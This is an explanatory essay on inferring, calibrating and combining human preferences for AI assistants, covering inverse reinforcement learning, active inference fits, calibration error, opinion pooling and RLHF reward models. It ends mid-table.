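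One known task isn't enough to infer what a person believes about the controls. If the person always heads for the same place, their actions fit the belief that every button leads straight there. Several tasks with different destinations rule this out, because the same beliefs have to explain the person's actions in all of them. In a simulated grid world, Reddy and colleagues recovered accurate rewards from a user with mistaken beliefs about the controls. The standard method, which assumed that the user understood the controls, learned the wrong rewards. A method that tried to learn beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than Reddy and colleagues' method.

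Reddy and colleagues also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which players use thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed, and their actions made more sense if they thought the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers then had a program replace each action with one that would produce the movement the player seemed to expect. Players landed safely more often, and their agreement that the game did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

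The study with people is less informative about preferences than the simulation. Everyone was trying to land between the flags, so there were no unknown preferences to infer. The assistance also cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which might have made the game easier even if the inferred beliefs were wrong. A comparison with a version that only slowed the spacecraft down would help separate the two effects.

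Learning beliefs and preferences together can succeed when the observer already knows a lot about the task. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) simulated an animal that travels between two boxes where food appears and disappears. The animal is wrong about how quickly this happens, thinking, for example, that food appears in the first box with probability 0.2 at each step when the true figure is 0.15. It also has its own costs for travelling and for opening a box. Wu and colleagues report recovering both the mistaken beliefs and the costs from its behaviour.

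Wu and colleagues could do this because they had ruled out most alternatives in advance. The animal knew the structure of the task and was wrong only about a few numbers. The researchers could see everything the animal saw, and they fixed the value of food at 1, so they never had to consider an animal that hated food and held the opposite beliefs. A designer rarely knows this much about someone using an app.

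### Allowing for memory

People also act on beliefs they have partly forgotten. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models this with a simulated user in a T-shaped maze. The user can look into a room to see an object, and then has to walk to the matching object at one end of the T. At each step, the user may forget what they saw, but they choose sensibly given what they remember and how forgetful they are.

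With perfect memory, the user looks once and goes straight to the correct end. With a 40% chance of forgetting, they look for longer, and at 70% they sometimes turn back to check. A user who immediately forgets everything doesn't look and picks an end at random. An observer who ignored memory could easily conclude that this last user didn't care where they ended up, or that the one who turned back liked the room.

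Zhu and colleagues infer the forgetting rate by tracking many possible rates at once, along with what a user with each rate might currently remember. After each user action, they give more weight to the rates under which that action was likely. The average error fell by 90% within 45 steps and was below 0.01 after 100. Early on, the method sometimes couldn't distinguish a rate of 0.4 from 0.6, because users with these rates act alike for a while.

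They then trained an assistant that could remind the user of the object or, for a larger penalty, suggest where to go. It mostly did not intervene when users had good memories. It gave forgetful users reminders and some suggestions, and gave those with almost no memory more direct suggestions, since they would forget a reminder straight away.

All of these users were simulated, and the assistant knew the correct destination, so Zhu and colleagues were inferring the users' memory when their preferences were already known. If both memory and preferences were unknown, the user who picks an end at random could again be either forgetful or indifferent.

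### Changing the situation

Explanations that fit behaviour equally well in one situation can often be distinguished in another. Suppose the app's designers label the menus so clearly that everyone knows the setting is in A and not in B. The believed advantage of A is now 1, so the log-odds equal the preference. A few dozen visits with these labels would reveal more about the preference than a million without them, because the moderately keen user would open A 88% of the time, the desperate one almost always, and the one who wants to fail only 12% of the time.

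Rawat and Rust cite a general version of this by Haoyang Cao and colleagues (2021). If an observer sees the same person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects, the person's choices determine the rewards up to a constant. The proof requires the rewards to be the same in both environments. This is plausible when a menu is relabelled, but less so when someone uses an app both at work and at home.

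Economists often fix the value of one option instead. In a 2026 study that Rawat and Rust describe, Peter Lee and colleagues modelled people reading serialised fiction and set the value of stopping to zero, so that they could measure the value of each further chapter against it. Using data from one group of readers, their model accurately predicted how another group would respond in a field experiment.

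Fixing a value adds information only if the value is right. If a reader stops at midnight to get some sleep, a model that sets the value of that sleep to zero could attribute the decision to a dull chapter and still fit the reading record perfectly. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example in which the observer sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often people take it. This reward fits any behaviour exactly, but in general it isn't the true one.

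### When the model of human choice is wrong

Any method that infers preferences from behaviour depends on a model of how people choose, and that model is always somewhat wrong. In the menu example, the inferred preference is the log-odds divided by the believed advantage of menu A, so a wrong assumption about the size of that advantage can change the result greatly.

Suppose the observer's estimate of the advantage is too low by 0.05, and the log-odds are still 1. If the true advantage is 0.5, the inferred preference is 2.2 nats instead of 2, which is a tolerable error. If the true advantage is 0.1, the inferred preference is 20 nats instead of 10. If the true advantage is 0.02, the estimate is −0.03, and the observer infers a preference of 33 nats against finding the setting instead of 50 nats for it.

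In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan proved that a small worst-case bias in behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also proved that the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person under certain conditions, roughly that the rewards that best explain the behaviour stand out clearly from the alternatives. Their experiments with simulated and human data supported this more hopeful result, which suggests that better models of people usually lead to better estimates of what they want.

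*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, 2023) works out which mistakes the standard models can tolerate. If the model with exponential choice probabilities uses the wrong noise level, the inferred reward still ranks courses of action correctly. This is enough for a robot that only needs to find the best action, but a preference prior also needs to capture how strong each preference is, and a wrong noise level changes that.

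None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions lead to. Someone who keeps postponing a security update may care about security but give little weight to what happens next month. An observer who assumes this person is patient will infer that they don't mind being hacked. In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured the size of such errors and concluded that very mild mistakes in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

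The two pairs of results are compatible, since Hong and colleagues' guarantee holds only under their conditions. The menu calculation suggests that designers can put more trust in choices between options the user already knows. When a user picks between two finished drafts they have read, they know what each choice will give them, so any error in the beliefs the designer assumes they hold is likely to be small. When they pick between two unfamiliar menus, most of the inferred preference may come from the designer's guess about what they expected to find.

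## Calibrating and validating a preference prior

The numbers in a preference prior may be wrong, whether a designer sets them by hand, elicits them or infers them from behaviour. Ranking the outcomes is usually easy, since anyone can confirm that they prefer a correct message to a wrong one, but finding out how strongly they prefer it is much harder.

### Why strength matters as well as order

In the earlier example of an assistant with a message to send, the preference prior gave 0.9 to a correct message, and the assistant asked before sending. Suppose the designer lowers that figure to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for a wrong message. The prior still ranks a correct message above a wrong one and peace above an interruption. But asking now gains only 0.10 nats by making a wrong message less likely, down from 0.55. The interruption still loses 0.41 nats, so the assistant sends the message without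 asking.

Asking raises the chance of a correct message by 0.25. If *p* is the preference for a correct message, the assistant asks when

$$0.25\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} > \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}$$

The two sides are equal when *p* is about 0.835. Lowering the preference to 0.8 would therefore have been enough to stop the questions. The ranking of the four combinations (correct or wrong, with or without an interruption) is the same at 0.8 as at 0.9.

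This calculation leaves out information gain, whose influence also depends on the strength of the preference prior. Nehrer, Laursen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing ActiveInference.jl* that an agent with a weak preference prior prioritizes gathering information, while one with a strong prior prioritizes its preferred outcomes. Weakening the preference for a correct message gives the assistant less reason to ask a question to get the message right, and gives information gain relatively more influence on the decision.

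These strengths affect people's choices when outcomes are uncertain. A designer could ask the user how often the assistant's first guess would have to be right before they'd rather not be asked the question. Someone who says 77% has a preference of about 0.9 for a correct message, and someone who says 50% has a preference of about 0.71, provided that both dislike interruptions as much as the example assumes. Some researchers doubt that these strengths exist, which is fair when people choose between two finished drafts. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that if we can observe rewards only through pairwise comparisons, it isn't clear that there is any meaningful numerical reward beyond the order.

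### Fitting strengths to choices

Few people could state the strength of a preference with much confidence, so researchers usually estimate it from choices. Suppose the assistant offers a question with each draft, and the user either answers it or sends the draft straight away. If the user chooses by the usual active inference rule, they will answer 54% of the time with a preference of 0.9 and 42% of the time with a preference of 0.6. A fitting program calculates how probable the user's actual choices would be under many possible preference values, then keeps the value that makes them most probable.

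If the user answers 54 of 100 questions, the best estimate is 0.91, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.98. The switching point of 0.835 is well inside that interval, so 100 choices aren't enough to determine whether this user's assistant should ask.

An interval that wide is one sign that the fit has failed. Another is that the program reaches different answers from different starting points. A third is an estimate at the very edge of the range the program searched, because a more extreme value might have fitted just as well.

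The same approach can fit the whole shape of a preference prior. In *Context-Dependent Risk Aversion* (Cuevas Rivera, Ott and colleagues, 2018), 35 people each made 384 choices between a safe bet and a risky one. The choices came in rounds of eight, and participants lost all their points for a round unless they finished it above a threshold. Taken literally, these rules imply a preference prior that is flat below the threshold and jumps at it.

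The researchers compared three curves. An S-shaped curve could reproduce the jump, a bell curve favoured totals near a particular value, and an exponential curve rose steadily with no threshold. The exponential curve described people's choices best, by a wide margin. Fitting each person separately also worked much better than using one set of values for everybody.

The fitted curves fell into two groups. People with steep curves gave relatively little value to totals below the threshold, while people with shallow curves seemed to want more points regardless of the threshold. The two groups did about equally well at the task. Cuevas Rivera and colleagues suggest that the second group may have been less motivated, which is plausible because everyone received €10 however well they played. The fit also estimated how consistently each person chose, and for some people the estimates made most decisions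 nearly random. Those people's curves are weak evidence of what they wanted, because the shape of the curve hardly changes their predicted choices.

### Recovering known values

A fitting program will return an estimate of a preference parameter even when the data contain almost no information about it. To check for this, researchers simulate choices by people whose preferences they have set, fit the model to those choices, and see whether the estimates match the values they set. This check, called parameter recovery, is one of those missing from the hand-tuned model of pointing described earlier.

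Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022), in *Active inference and the two-step task*, ran this check on a task psychologists often use to study planning. A participant picks one of two options. Each option leads to its own second stage 70% of the time and to the other option's second stage 30% of the time. The participant then picks again and wins or loses with a probability that drifts over the session. The model's preference prior has a single strength parameter, λ, and puts winning 2λ nats above losing.

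The correlations between true and recovered preference strengths were 0.85 and 0.74 in the two datasets tested. The program often recovered weak preferences accurately but underestimated many strong ones. When the preference strength λ is 1, the good outcome has a preference probability of 0.88. When λ is 3, the probability is 0.998, and the preference outweighs information gain so much that strengthening it further barely changes behaviour. Most participants' fitted λ values were either below 1 or close to 10, the highest value allowed.

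As with the users looking for a setting, preference strengths that produce the same behaviour in one task may produce different behaviour in another. The good outcome is better by 6 nats when λ is 3 and by 20 nats when λ is 10, so an assistant with the higher strength would interrupt its user to avoid much smaller risks.

Recovery can also fail even when repeated fits agree with each other. Poschl (2026), in *Active inference with reusable state-dependent value profiles*, proposes that an agent keeps a few profiles, each a bundle of preferences, habits and decisiveness, and blends them according to its estimate of the current situation. A person might have one profile for work email and another for messages to friends. Poschl simulated an agent with two profiles, one for a volatile environment and one for a stable environment, and set their decisiveness at 2 and 4. In the run he reports in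 detail, he fitted the model five times to overlapping parts of the data, and each fit returned 5, the top of the search range, for both profiles.

The program did recover the volatile profile's stronger habit of asking for hints. Poschl concludes that this task reveals differences in habits better than differences in decisiveness. The simulation didn't vary how strongly the agent preferred each outcome, so it doesn't show whether the program could recover the strength of those preferences.

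### Comparing rival models

Since different combinations of beliefs and preferences can explain the same behaviour, researchers also fit competing models and compare them. A model with more adjustable parameters nearly always fits better, so the comparison must penalise complexity. The comparison can fail because the models score about equally, because their ranking depends on the penalty, or because the best-scoring model still misses something obvious in the data.

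Mirza, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Human visual exploration reduces uncertainty about the sensed world*, tracked the eyes of 22 people as they categorised scenes made of four hidden squares. Looking at a square revealed what was in it. For example, a bird next to a cat meant "flee", and a bird next to a seed meant "feed". A correct answer won two points, a wrong one lost four, and each extra look carried a larger penalty than the last. The researchers used a model to estimate how strongly each person preferred being right and being quick, and how much they relied on a fixed habit such as scanning in reading order.

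A model with information gain described every participant better than one without it. The total difference in log evidence was about 888, or 40 per person, where 5 usually counts as very strong. This is convincing evidence that people look where they expect to learn something. However, the model without information gain was a weak alternative, because only habit could make it favor one hidden square over another.

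Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) compared active inference with two reinforcement learning models in *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*. In their game, 25 people chose 120 times between a path that always gave six apples and a risky path that gave anywhere from none to twelve. A ranger would often tell them, for one apple, whether the risky path was in its good or bad condition. The active inference model scored best on a measure that penalises extra parameters.

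Participants strongly favoured asking the ranger, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign of exploration. But asking also earns more apples on average. The risky path gives an average of 9.6 apples in its good condition and 2.4 in its bad one, so someone who asks and then takes the better path averages 7.8 apples, or 6.8 after paying the ranger, while someone who doesn't ask averages six. A person who had learned these odds and wanted only apples would ask every time. The reinforcement learning models were also basic, and a version with a bonus for trying unfamiliar options would have been a stronger rival. The winning model also didn't account for people sometimes taking the risky path late in the game when they knew it was in its bad condition.

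Results on the two-step task were more mixed. Gijsen and colleagues reanalysed four existing datasets, comparing active inference with the reinforcement learning model usually used for this task. Active inference did better in two datasets, with 24 and 21 people. In the other two, with 197 and 36 people, the result depended on which of two standard complexity penalties they used. Even where active inference did better, simulations from the fitted model only weakly reproduced a pattern in people's switching that may reflect deliberate exploration. The two models also learned from outcomes differently, and Gijsen and colleagues think this contributed to the better fit. A better fit therefore doesn't establish that the preference part of the model is right.

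Before trusting such a comparison, researchers can test whether it identifies the right model when they already know which one is right. This is called model recovery. Poschl generated choices from three models and fitted all three to each set of choices. One model had fixed settings, one produced less decisive choices under uncertainty, and one used profiles. Lower scores in the table are better.

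| Model that generated the choices | Score of fixed model | Score of uncertainty model | Score of profile model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 9 | 17 | 57 |
| Uncertainty | 12 | 18 | 57 |
| Profiles | 190 | 173 | 74 |

The comparison correctly identified choices from the profile model but misclassified choices from the uncertainty model as coming from the fixed model. It would therefore be informative if the profile model best fit a real person's choices, but a best fit by the fixed model wouldn't rule out that the person becomes less decisive when unsure, because this task and method can't detect that. All of Poschl's data are simulated, so it is not yet known which model best describes people.

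### Predicting new choices

A model can also fit quirks of one dataset that won't recur. To check for this, a researcher holds out some choices, fits the model to the rest, and uses it to predict the held-out choices. If it predicts them much less accurately than it fits the rest, it has overfit.

The four studies of people relied mainly on penalties for complexity instead. In one of these studies, Mirza and colleagues found that a combination of the fitted parameters explained 96% of the variation in a combination of performance measures. But the parameters and the measures came from the same sessions, and with only 22 people, searching for the best-matching combinations can inflate the result. Predicting the next session would have been a harder test.

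New choices can also show whether the strengths are right. A model is well calibrated if the things it predicts with 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, adapt to rankings. The researcher sorts predictions into bins by their probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average prediction and how often the event happened, and averages the gaps:

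$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{observed frequency}_b - \text{average prediction}_b\big|$$

Here *n*<sub>*b*</sub> is the number of predictions in bin *b*, and *n* is the total.

Suppose an assistant predicts which of two drafts a user will pick. It makes 100 predictions with 60% confidence, of which 55 are right, and 100 with 90% confidence, of which 75 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.15, so the expected calibration error is 0.10. A reliability diagram plots predicted probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. A well-calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, but this assistant's lie below it because it is overconfident.

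In this case, halving every log preference reduces the error to zero by turning the 90% predictions into 75% and the 60% predictions into 55%. The assistant still predicts that the user will pick the same drafts and is still right 65% of the time. But if the messaging assistant needed the same correction, its preference for a correct message would fall from 0.9 to 0.75, below the switching point, and it would stop asking.

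Most recent work on calibration concerns reward models, neural networks that learn from human judgements to score an AI system's responses. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on people's real conversations with AI systems. It uses half of a test set to convert score differences into probabilities, and reports good calibration on the other half. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that changing how a reward model represents and learns quality ratings cut calibration error from 26.7% to 5.2%, while accuracy rose from 70% to 91%.

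Accuracy and calibration often improve together, but not always. Thies and colleagues tested how well reward models pick the best of four responses. The better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, especially on safety and staying on topic, but less reliably on mathematics. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty and found that the model's size and starting point mattered most. Many earlier projects started from general-purpose models and would probably have done better with models already trained to judge responses.

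Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, learned reward models for simulated robots from 60 comparisons each. Their method had the lowest calibration error of the five they tested. That result comes from one task, run three times, and a program generated the answers using the same formula that the reward models assume. When crowdsourced workers answered instead, none of the methods predicted the answers well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the workers, since their method assumes a single person is answering.

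A low calibration error can be misleading. If two drafts appear in random order, an assistant that always gives the left-hand one a 50% chance of being chosen is perfectly calibrated but useless. Errors in different situations can also cancel out. An assistant might predict that a user will choose the formal draft 80% of the time, when the true figure is 95% at work and 65% at home. If half the choices come from each setting, the calibration error is zero.

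Thies and colleagues also prove that good calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee good calibration on longer rankings. In their example, all six orders of three items are equally likely, but the model assigns a probability of one third to one order, one third to its reverse, and one twelfth to each of the others. It correctly predicts 50% for every pair, but gives two of the orders twice their true probability. If the items were three drafts, such a model would represent a user with no consistent taste as someone who probably has one of two opposite tastes.

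### Repeating the fit later

Even a well-calibrated prior describes users only as they were when they made the choices. The last check is to repeat the procedure with the same person weeks or months later.

Some preferences are fairly stable over time. Kris Kirby, in *One-Year Temporal Stability of Delay-Discount Rates* (2009), measured how steeply students discounted money they would receive later. The correlation between two measurements fell from roughly 0.8 over five weeks to roughly 0.6 over 57 weeks. Measured stability also depends on the method. In *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits* (2017), Renato Frey and colleagues retested some participants after six months and found that people's descriptions of their own risk-taking were much more stable than their choices in gambling tasks.

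There is less evidence for active inference models. Gijsen and colleagues cite earlier work in which fitted parameters correlated across time. Mirza and colleagues found changes within a single session. In their best model, people improved over five blocks because their preferences for being right and, especially, for being quick grew stronger, even though the points on offer stayed the same. None of the parameters that could vary between blocks represented skill at reading the scenes, so an increase in skill may have appeared in the model as a stronger preference.

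A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that an old prior will still work, because it shows only that the people with the strongest preferences at first still tend to have the strongest later. If every user's preference for a correct message weakened by the same number of nats, the correlation between the two sets of strengths would be perfect, but many assistants using the old prior would ask unwanted questions.

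Sampling noise can also look like a change in preference. Suppose a user's preference for a correct message stays at 0.9, and the designer estimates it twice, from 100 choices each time. The two estimates will fall on opposite sides of 0.835 about 30% of the time. Before concluding that the user has changed, the designer should check whether two estimates from the same week would differ as much.

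### When the model predicts choices the person regrets

A preference prior can pass all of these tests and still misstate what the person would endorse. In the threshold game, for example, points below the threshold were worthless under the rules, but the best-fitting curves gave them some value. Cuevas Rivera and colleagues treat the curve as the strategy a person believes will win, which may not match the rules. The curve is suitable for predicting behaviour, but an assistant that used it to play for the person would sometimes take the safe bet on the last turn, when only the risky one could reach the threshold.

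Habits raise the same problem outside the laboratory. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song offered people a way to limit their future screen time, and many used their phones substantially less as a result. They estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. A model that predicted this use perfectly would therefore still overstate how much of it people wanted.

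More choices of the same kind can't correct this, so a designer needs other evidence. If the person mentioned earlier, who sends messages without rereading them, is annoyed each time a wrong one goes out, the fitted preference for correct messages is probably too weak. Choices made in advance can also help. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack for the following week, then let them choose again when the day came. People picked unhealthy snacks much more often the second time. Both choices reflect real preferences, so a designer has to decide which one the assistant should serve.

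Satisfaction reported after an experience has its own biases. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had 32 people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. Another trial added 30 seconds during which the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasant. When asked which trial they would repeat, 69% chose the longer one. An assistant that relied on ratings given after a task could similarly learn to make the end of a badly run task pleasant.

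Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec argued in *The Experience of Regret* (1995) that in the short term people tend to regret what they did, and in the long term what they failed to do. Calibrating an assistant with a survey sent an hour after a purchase could therefore make it more cautious than using a survey sent a year later.

Careful reflection doesn't always improve people's choices either. In *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked some students to analyse why they liked or disliked several posters before choosing one to take home. Three weeks later, these students were less happy with their posters than students who hadn't analysed their reasons. For something like the tone of an email, a designer might learn more by letting the user try a setting for a few weeks than by asking them to justify it.

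## Combining the preferences of different people

Even a well-calibrated preference prior describes only one person, but many systems need a single prior that represents multiple people. An office has one thermostat for everyone in the room. An app needs default settings before anyone has opened it, and an assistant with a new user has to act before it has any evidence about them.

When a system can give different people different results, it's usually better to keep their preferences separate. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two responses, where half the users value only one response and half value only the other. Any fixed mixture of the two responses delivers half of the possible value on average, while choosing the response by user type can deliver all of it.

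Shared accounts make this harder because the record mixes several people's behaviour. In *As One and Many*, Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) simulated a group of active inference agents that acted as a single agent, then fitted one model to the group's behaviour. Even in a simple task, the relationship between that model and the members' own models was not straightforward. A designer who fits one preference prior to a household's thermostat records shouldn't assume it is the average of the residents' priors.

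### Averaging or multiplying

Suppose Ana and Ben share an office whose heating has three settings. Ana likes it cool, Ben likes it warm, and both find medium acceptable. A designer can combine their preferences by linear pooling, which averages their probabilities for each setting. Geometric pooling with equal weights instead multiplies the two probabilities for each setting, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to one.

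| | Cool | Medium | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Ben | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Averaged | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Geometric mean | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

Averaging ranks the compromise last and the geometric mean ranks it first. The general form of the geometric rule, with a weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub> for each person and weights that add up to one, is

$$p^*(o) \propto \prod_i p_i^*(o)^{w_i}$$

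Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted average of log preferences, so the rule ranks settings by their average pragmatic value. Medium gives both people ln 0.20, or −1.61. Cool gives Ana −0.24 but Ben −4.61, for an average of −2.42, so medium is better by 0.81 nats. A system with one new user who is equally likely to resemble Ana or Ben should also start with medium, because each setting's expected log preference is the same average.

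*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) describes averaging as equivalent to random dictatorship, in which the system picks one person by lottery and uses that person's distribution. That can be a fair way to take turns. But a thermostat that used the averaged distribution as its own preferences would rate each extreme 0.69 nats above medium, and might settle on one of them permanently.

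Lee and colleagues also ask whether pooling can leave everyone better off than if the system drew outcomes at random from each person's own distribution. Averaging never does, and geometric pooling sometimes does, but only when there are three or more outcomes. For example, if one person gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and another gives them 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08, the geometric pool gives their shared favourite 0.92, and both gain slightly. Ana and Ben disagree too much, so both lose. The test is also rather easy for pooling to pass, since a person choosing alone is unlikely to pick their favourite only nine times in ten.

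### What each rule assumes

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) explains that, with three or more possible outcomes, averaging is the only way to combine people's distributions that meets two requirements. First, if everyone holds the same distribution, the group should hold it too. Second, the group's probability for any event should depend only on the probabilities people gave to that event. The second requirement stops anyone from changing the result by adding or merging options.

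Geometric pooling lacks this protection. If the settings screen merged cool and medium into "not warm", the geometric mean would give warm 0.16 instead of 0.24, while averaging would give it 0.40 either way. The advantage of geometric pooling is that people can update on shared evidence before or after pooling and get the same answer. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula has both properties, except the trivial rule of adopting one person's distribution.

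These arguments concern beliefs, and not all of them carry over to preferences. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying probabilities without taking a root when each person has private evidence. If two forecasters with separate evidence each give rain a 0.9 chance, the normalized product is about 0.99, which is reasonable because together they know more than either alone. But Ana and Ben are each reporting their own preferences, not estimating the same fact. If both gave medium 0.9, their agreement wouldn't show that either wanted it more than they had said.

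For preferences, the important assumption in the geometric rule is that a nat represents the same strength of preference for everyone. This is doubtful when strengths are inferred from choices, because a careless person's choices look like those of someone with weak preferences. Unless the designer allows for the difference in noise, the careless person gets less say over the temperature. One advantage of the rule is that it adds log preferences, which makes it a weighted sum of people's utilities. Choices reveal utilities only up to an added constant, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that only a weighted sum then gives a definite best policy.

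The geometric rule also gives people something close to a veto. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that low probabilities influence its result more than they influence an average. This protects Ben from a setting he can't stand, but it also rewards exaggeration. If Ben claimed his preferences were 0.0001/0.0001/0.9998, the geometric mean would raise warm from 0.24 to 0.88, while averaging would raise it only from 0.40 to 0.50. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, conclude that no single rule works for every occasion. For a shared office, the geometric mean seems the better starting point if the designer has measured preferences well and people have little reason to exaggerate.

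### Starting a new user from the population

A pooled prior is a reasonable guess about a new user, but the system shouldn't keep using it once it starts to observe that person's own choices. A hierarchical model handles this transition by treating each user's preferences as a draw from a population distribution and estimating the preferences and the distribution together. Murray-Smith and colleagues don't discuss hierarchical models, but they list as one advantage of Bayesian methods that a strong prior can make up for sparse data about a particular user.

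In the simplest version, where preference strengths follow a bell curve across users, the estimate for one person is a weighted average:

$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{own data} + (1-w)\times \text{population average}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

Here τ is the standard deviation of preferences between users, and *s* is the standard error of the estimate from the person's own choices. In the messaging example, 100 choices gave a standard error of about 0.8 nats. Suppose users' preferences for a correct message average 2.2 nats, equivalent to a probability of 0.9, and τ is 0.5. The person's own data then get a weight of 0.28. For most users, this weighting improves the estimate, cutting the typical error from 0.8 nats to 0.42.

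Combining people's preferences works badly for someone unusual. For example, a user might have a true preference of 0.6 (0.41 nats) and would rather the assistant sent messages without asking. After 100 of this user's choices, the model's estimate will typically be about 0.845 (1.69 nats). That is still above the switching point of 0.835, so the assistant keeps asking. It would stop after about 120 choices. If the population were half as varied, it would need nearly 500, because the model would pull its estimate more strongly toward the population average.

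The bell curve is part of the problem because it makes this user an extreme outlier, more than three standard deviations from the average, when there may be a whole group of similar people. If the model included such a group, with a tenth of the population and a preference that was already known, about 60 choices would be enough. That is still slow, and asking the user directly how often they want to be asked would probably settle the matter sooner.

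### What pooled comparisons learn

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers of AI assistants often fit a single reward model to comparisons from many people, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, and then train the assistant to score well on it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what the reward model learns when people differ in ways its inputs don't capture. They call these differences hidden context.

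"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons from different people ranks options by Borda count, a well-known voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of winning against the others. This ranking can be very different from one based on average utility. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would slightly prefer not to see information about Pell Grants, which help students from poorer families pay for college. Training on their comparisons therefore makes the chatbot mention the grants less, although the information matters a great deal to the minority who need it.

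Suppose the information is a loss of 0.1 units to 80% of users and a gain of 5 to the rest, and everyone always chooses the option they like better. The information has an average utility of 0.92 units but loses 80% of its comparisons. The comparisons would look the same if the gain were only 0.01. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can, in general, recover the order of average utilities from such data, however much of it there is. The reward model does get this order right in some cases, for example when individual deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every option and are independent between options.

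Pooling Ana and Ben's comparisons loses information in the same way. If each always picks the setting they prefer, every pair of settings splits evenly, so a pooled model would rate all three the same. If they choose with the ordinary Bradley-Terry noise, the pooled model gives 0.30/0.41/0.30. This ranks medium first, but by only 0.31 nats, compared with 0.81 when their log preferences are averaged. As with a single user, the noise carries the information about preference strength.

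Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, because someone can help their favourite option by ranking its main rival last, even if that rival is their second choice. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a method by Kleine Buening and colleagues that uses medians to make such misreporting less worthwhile.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide distribution suggests that something hidden is affecting people's judgements. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. In one version of the method, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two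 were combined. So the method detected the mixture without labels showing which criterion each rater had used.

They then scored each response by the low end of its distribution, which penalises responses that some raters would strongly dislike. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. The best version of the cautious scoring did so 13% of the time, with only slightly lower accuracy on helpfulness. But the hidden difference between raters in this test was in their instructions. Differences in people's values may be less clear-cut, and scoring by the low end could give a small group with extreme preferences a lot of power.

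### How much a single model can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the person implied by a pooled reward model a "mythical user". They measure the harm of serving this user with a ratio called distortion. It is the highest average utility the system could have delivered divided by the average it does deliver, in the worst possible population, so a perfect system has a distortion of 1.

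If each person supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

where utilities run from 0 to 1 and β measures how reliably people choose the option with higher utility. When β is 1, the limit is 1.08, so little need be lost. When β is 4, it is 2.07, and even the best method could deliver less than half of the possible average utility. More users wouldn't help. Many repeated comparisons from the same person would, because they reveal that person's utilities, which is a good reason to keep each user's answers together.

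An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about twice as large when β is large, and can grow exponentially with β under the usual requirement that the trained model stay close to the original. Brodkey and colleagues summarise a 2026 result by Oko and colleagues, in which RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to β if developers cap extreme rewards and draw both responses in each comparison independently from the original model. These are all worst cases, and a real population may be much easier to serve.

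A good average can hide losses for particular groups. Brodkey and colleagues tested this by simulating one comparison per person from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They compared the result for each of six overlapping groups with the best fixed mixture of coffees for that group. The groups included everyone together and subsets defined by age, gender and coffee expertise.

| Method | Average distortion for the worst-off group |
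|---|---|
| One mixture for everyone, by Nash learning | 1.28 |
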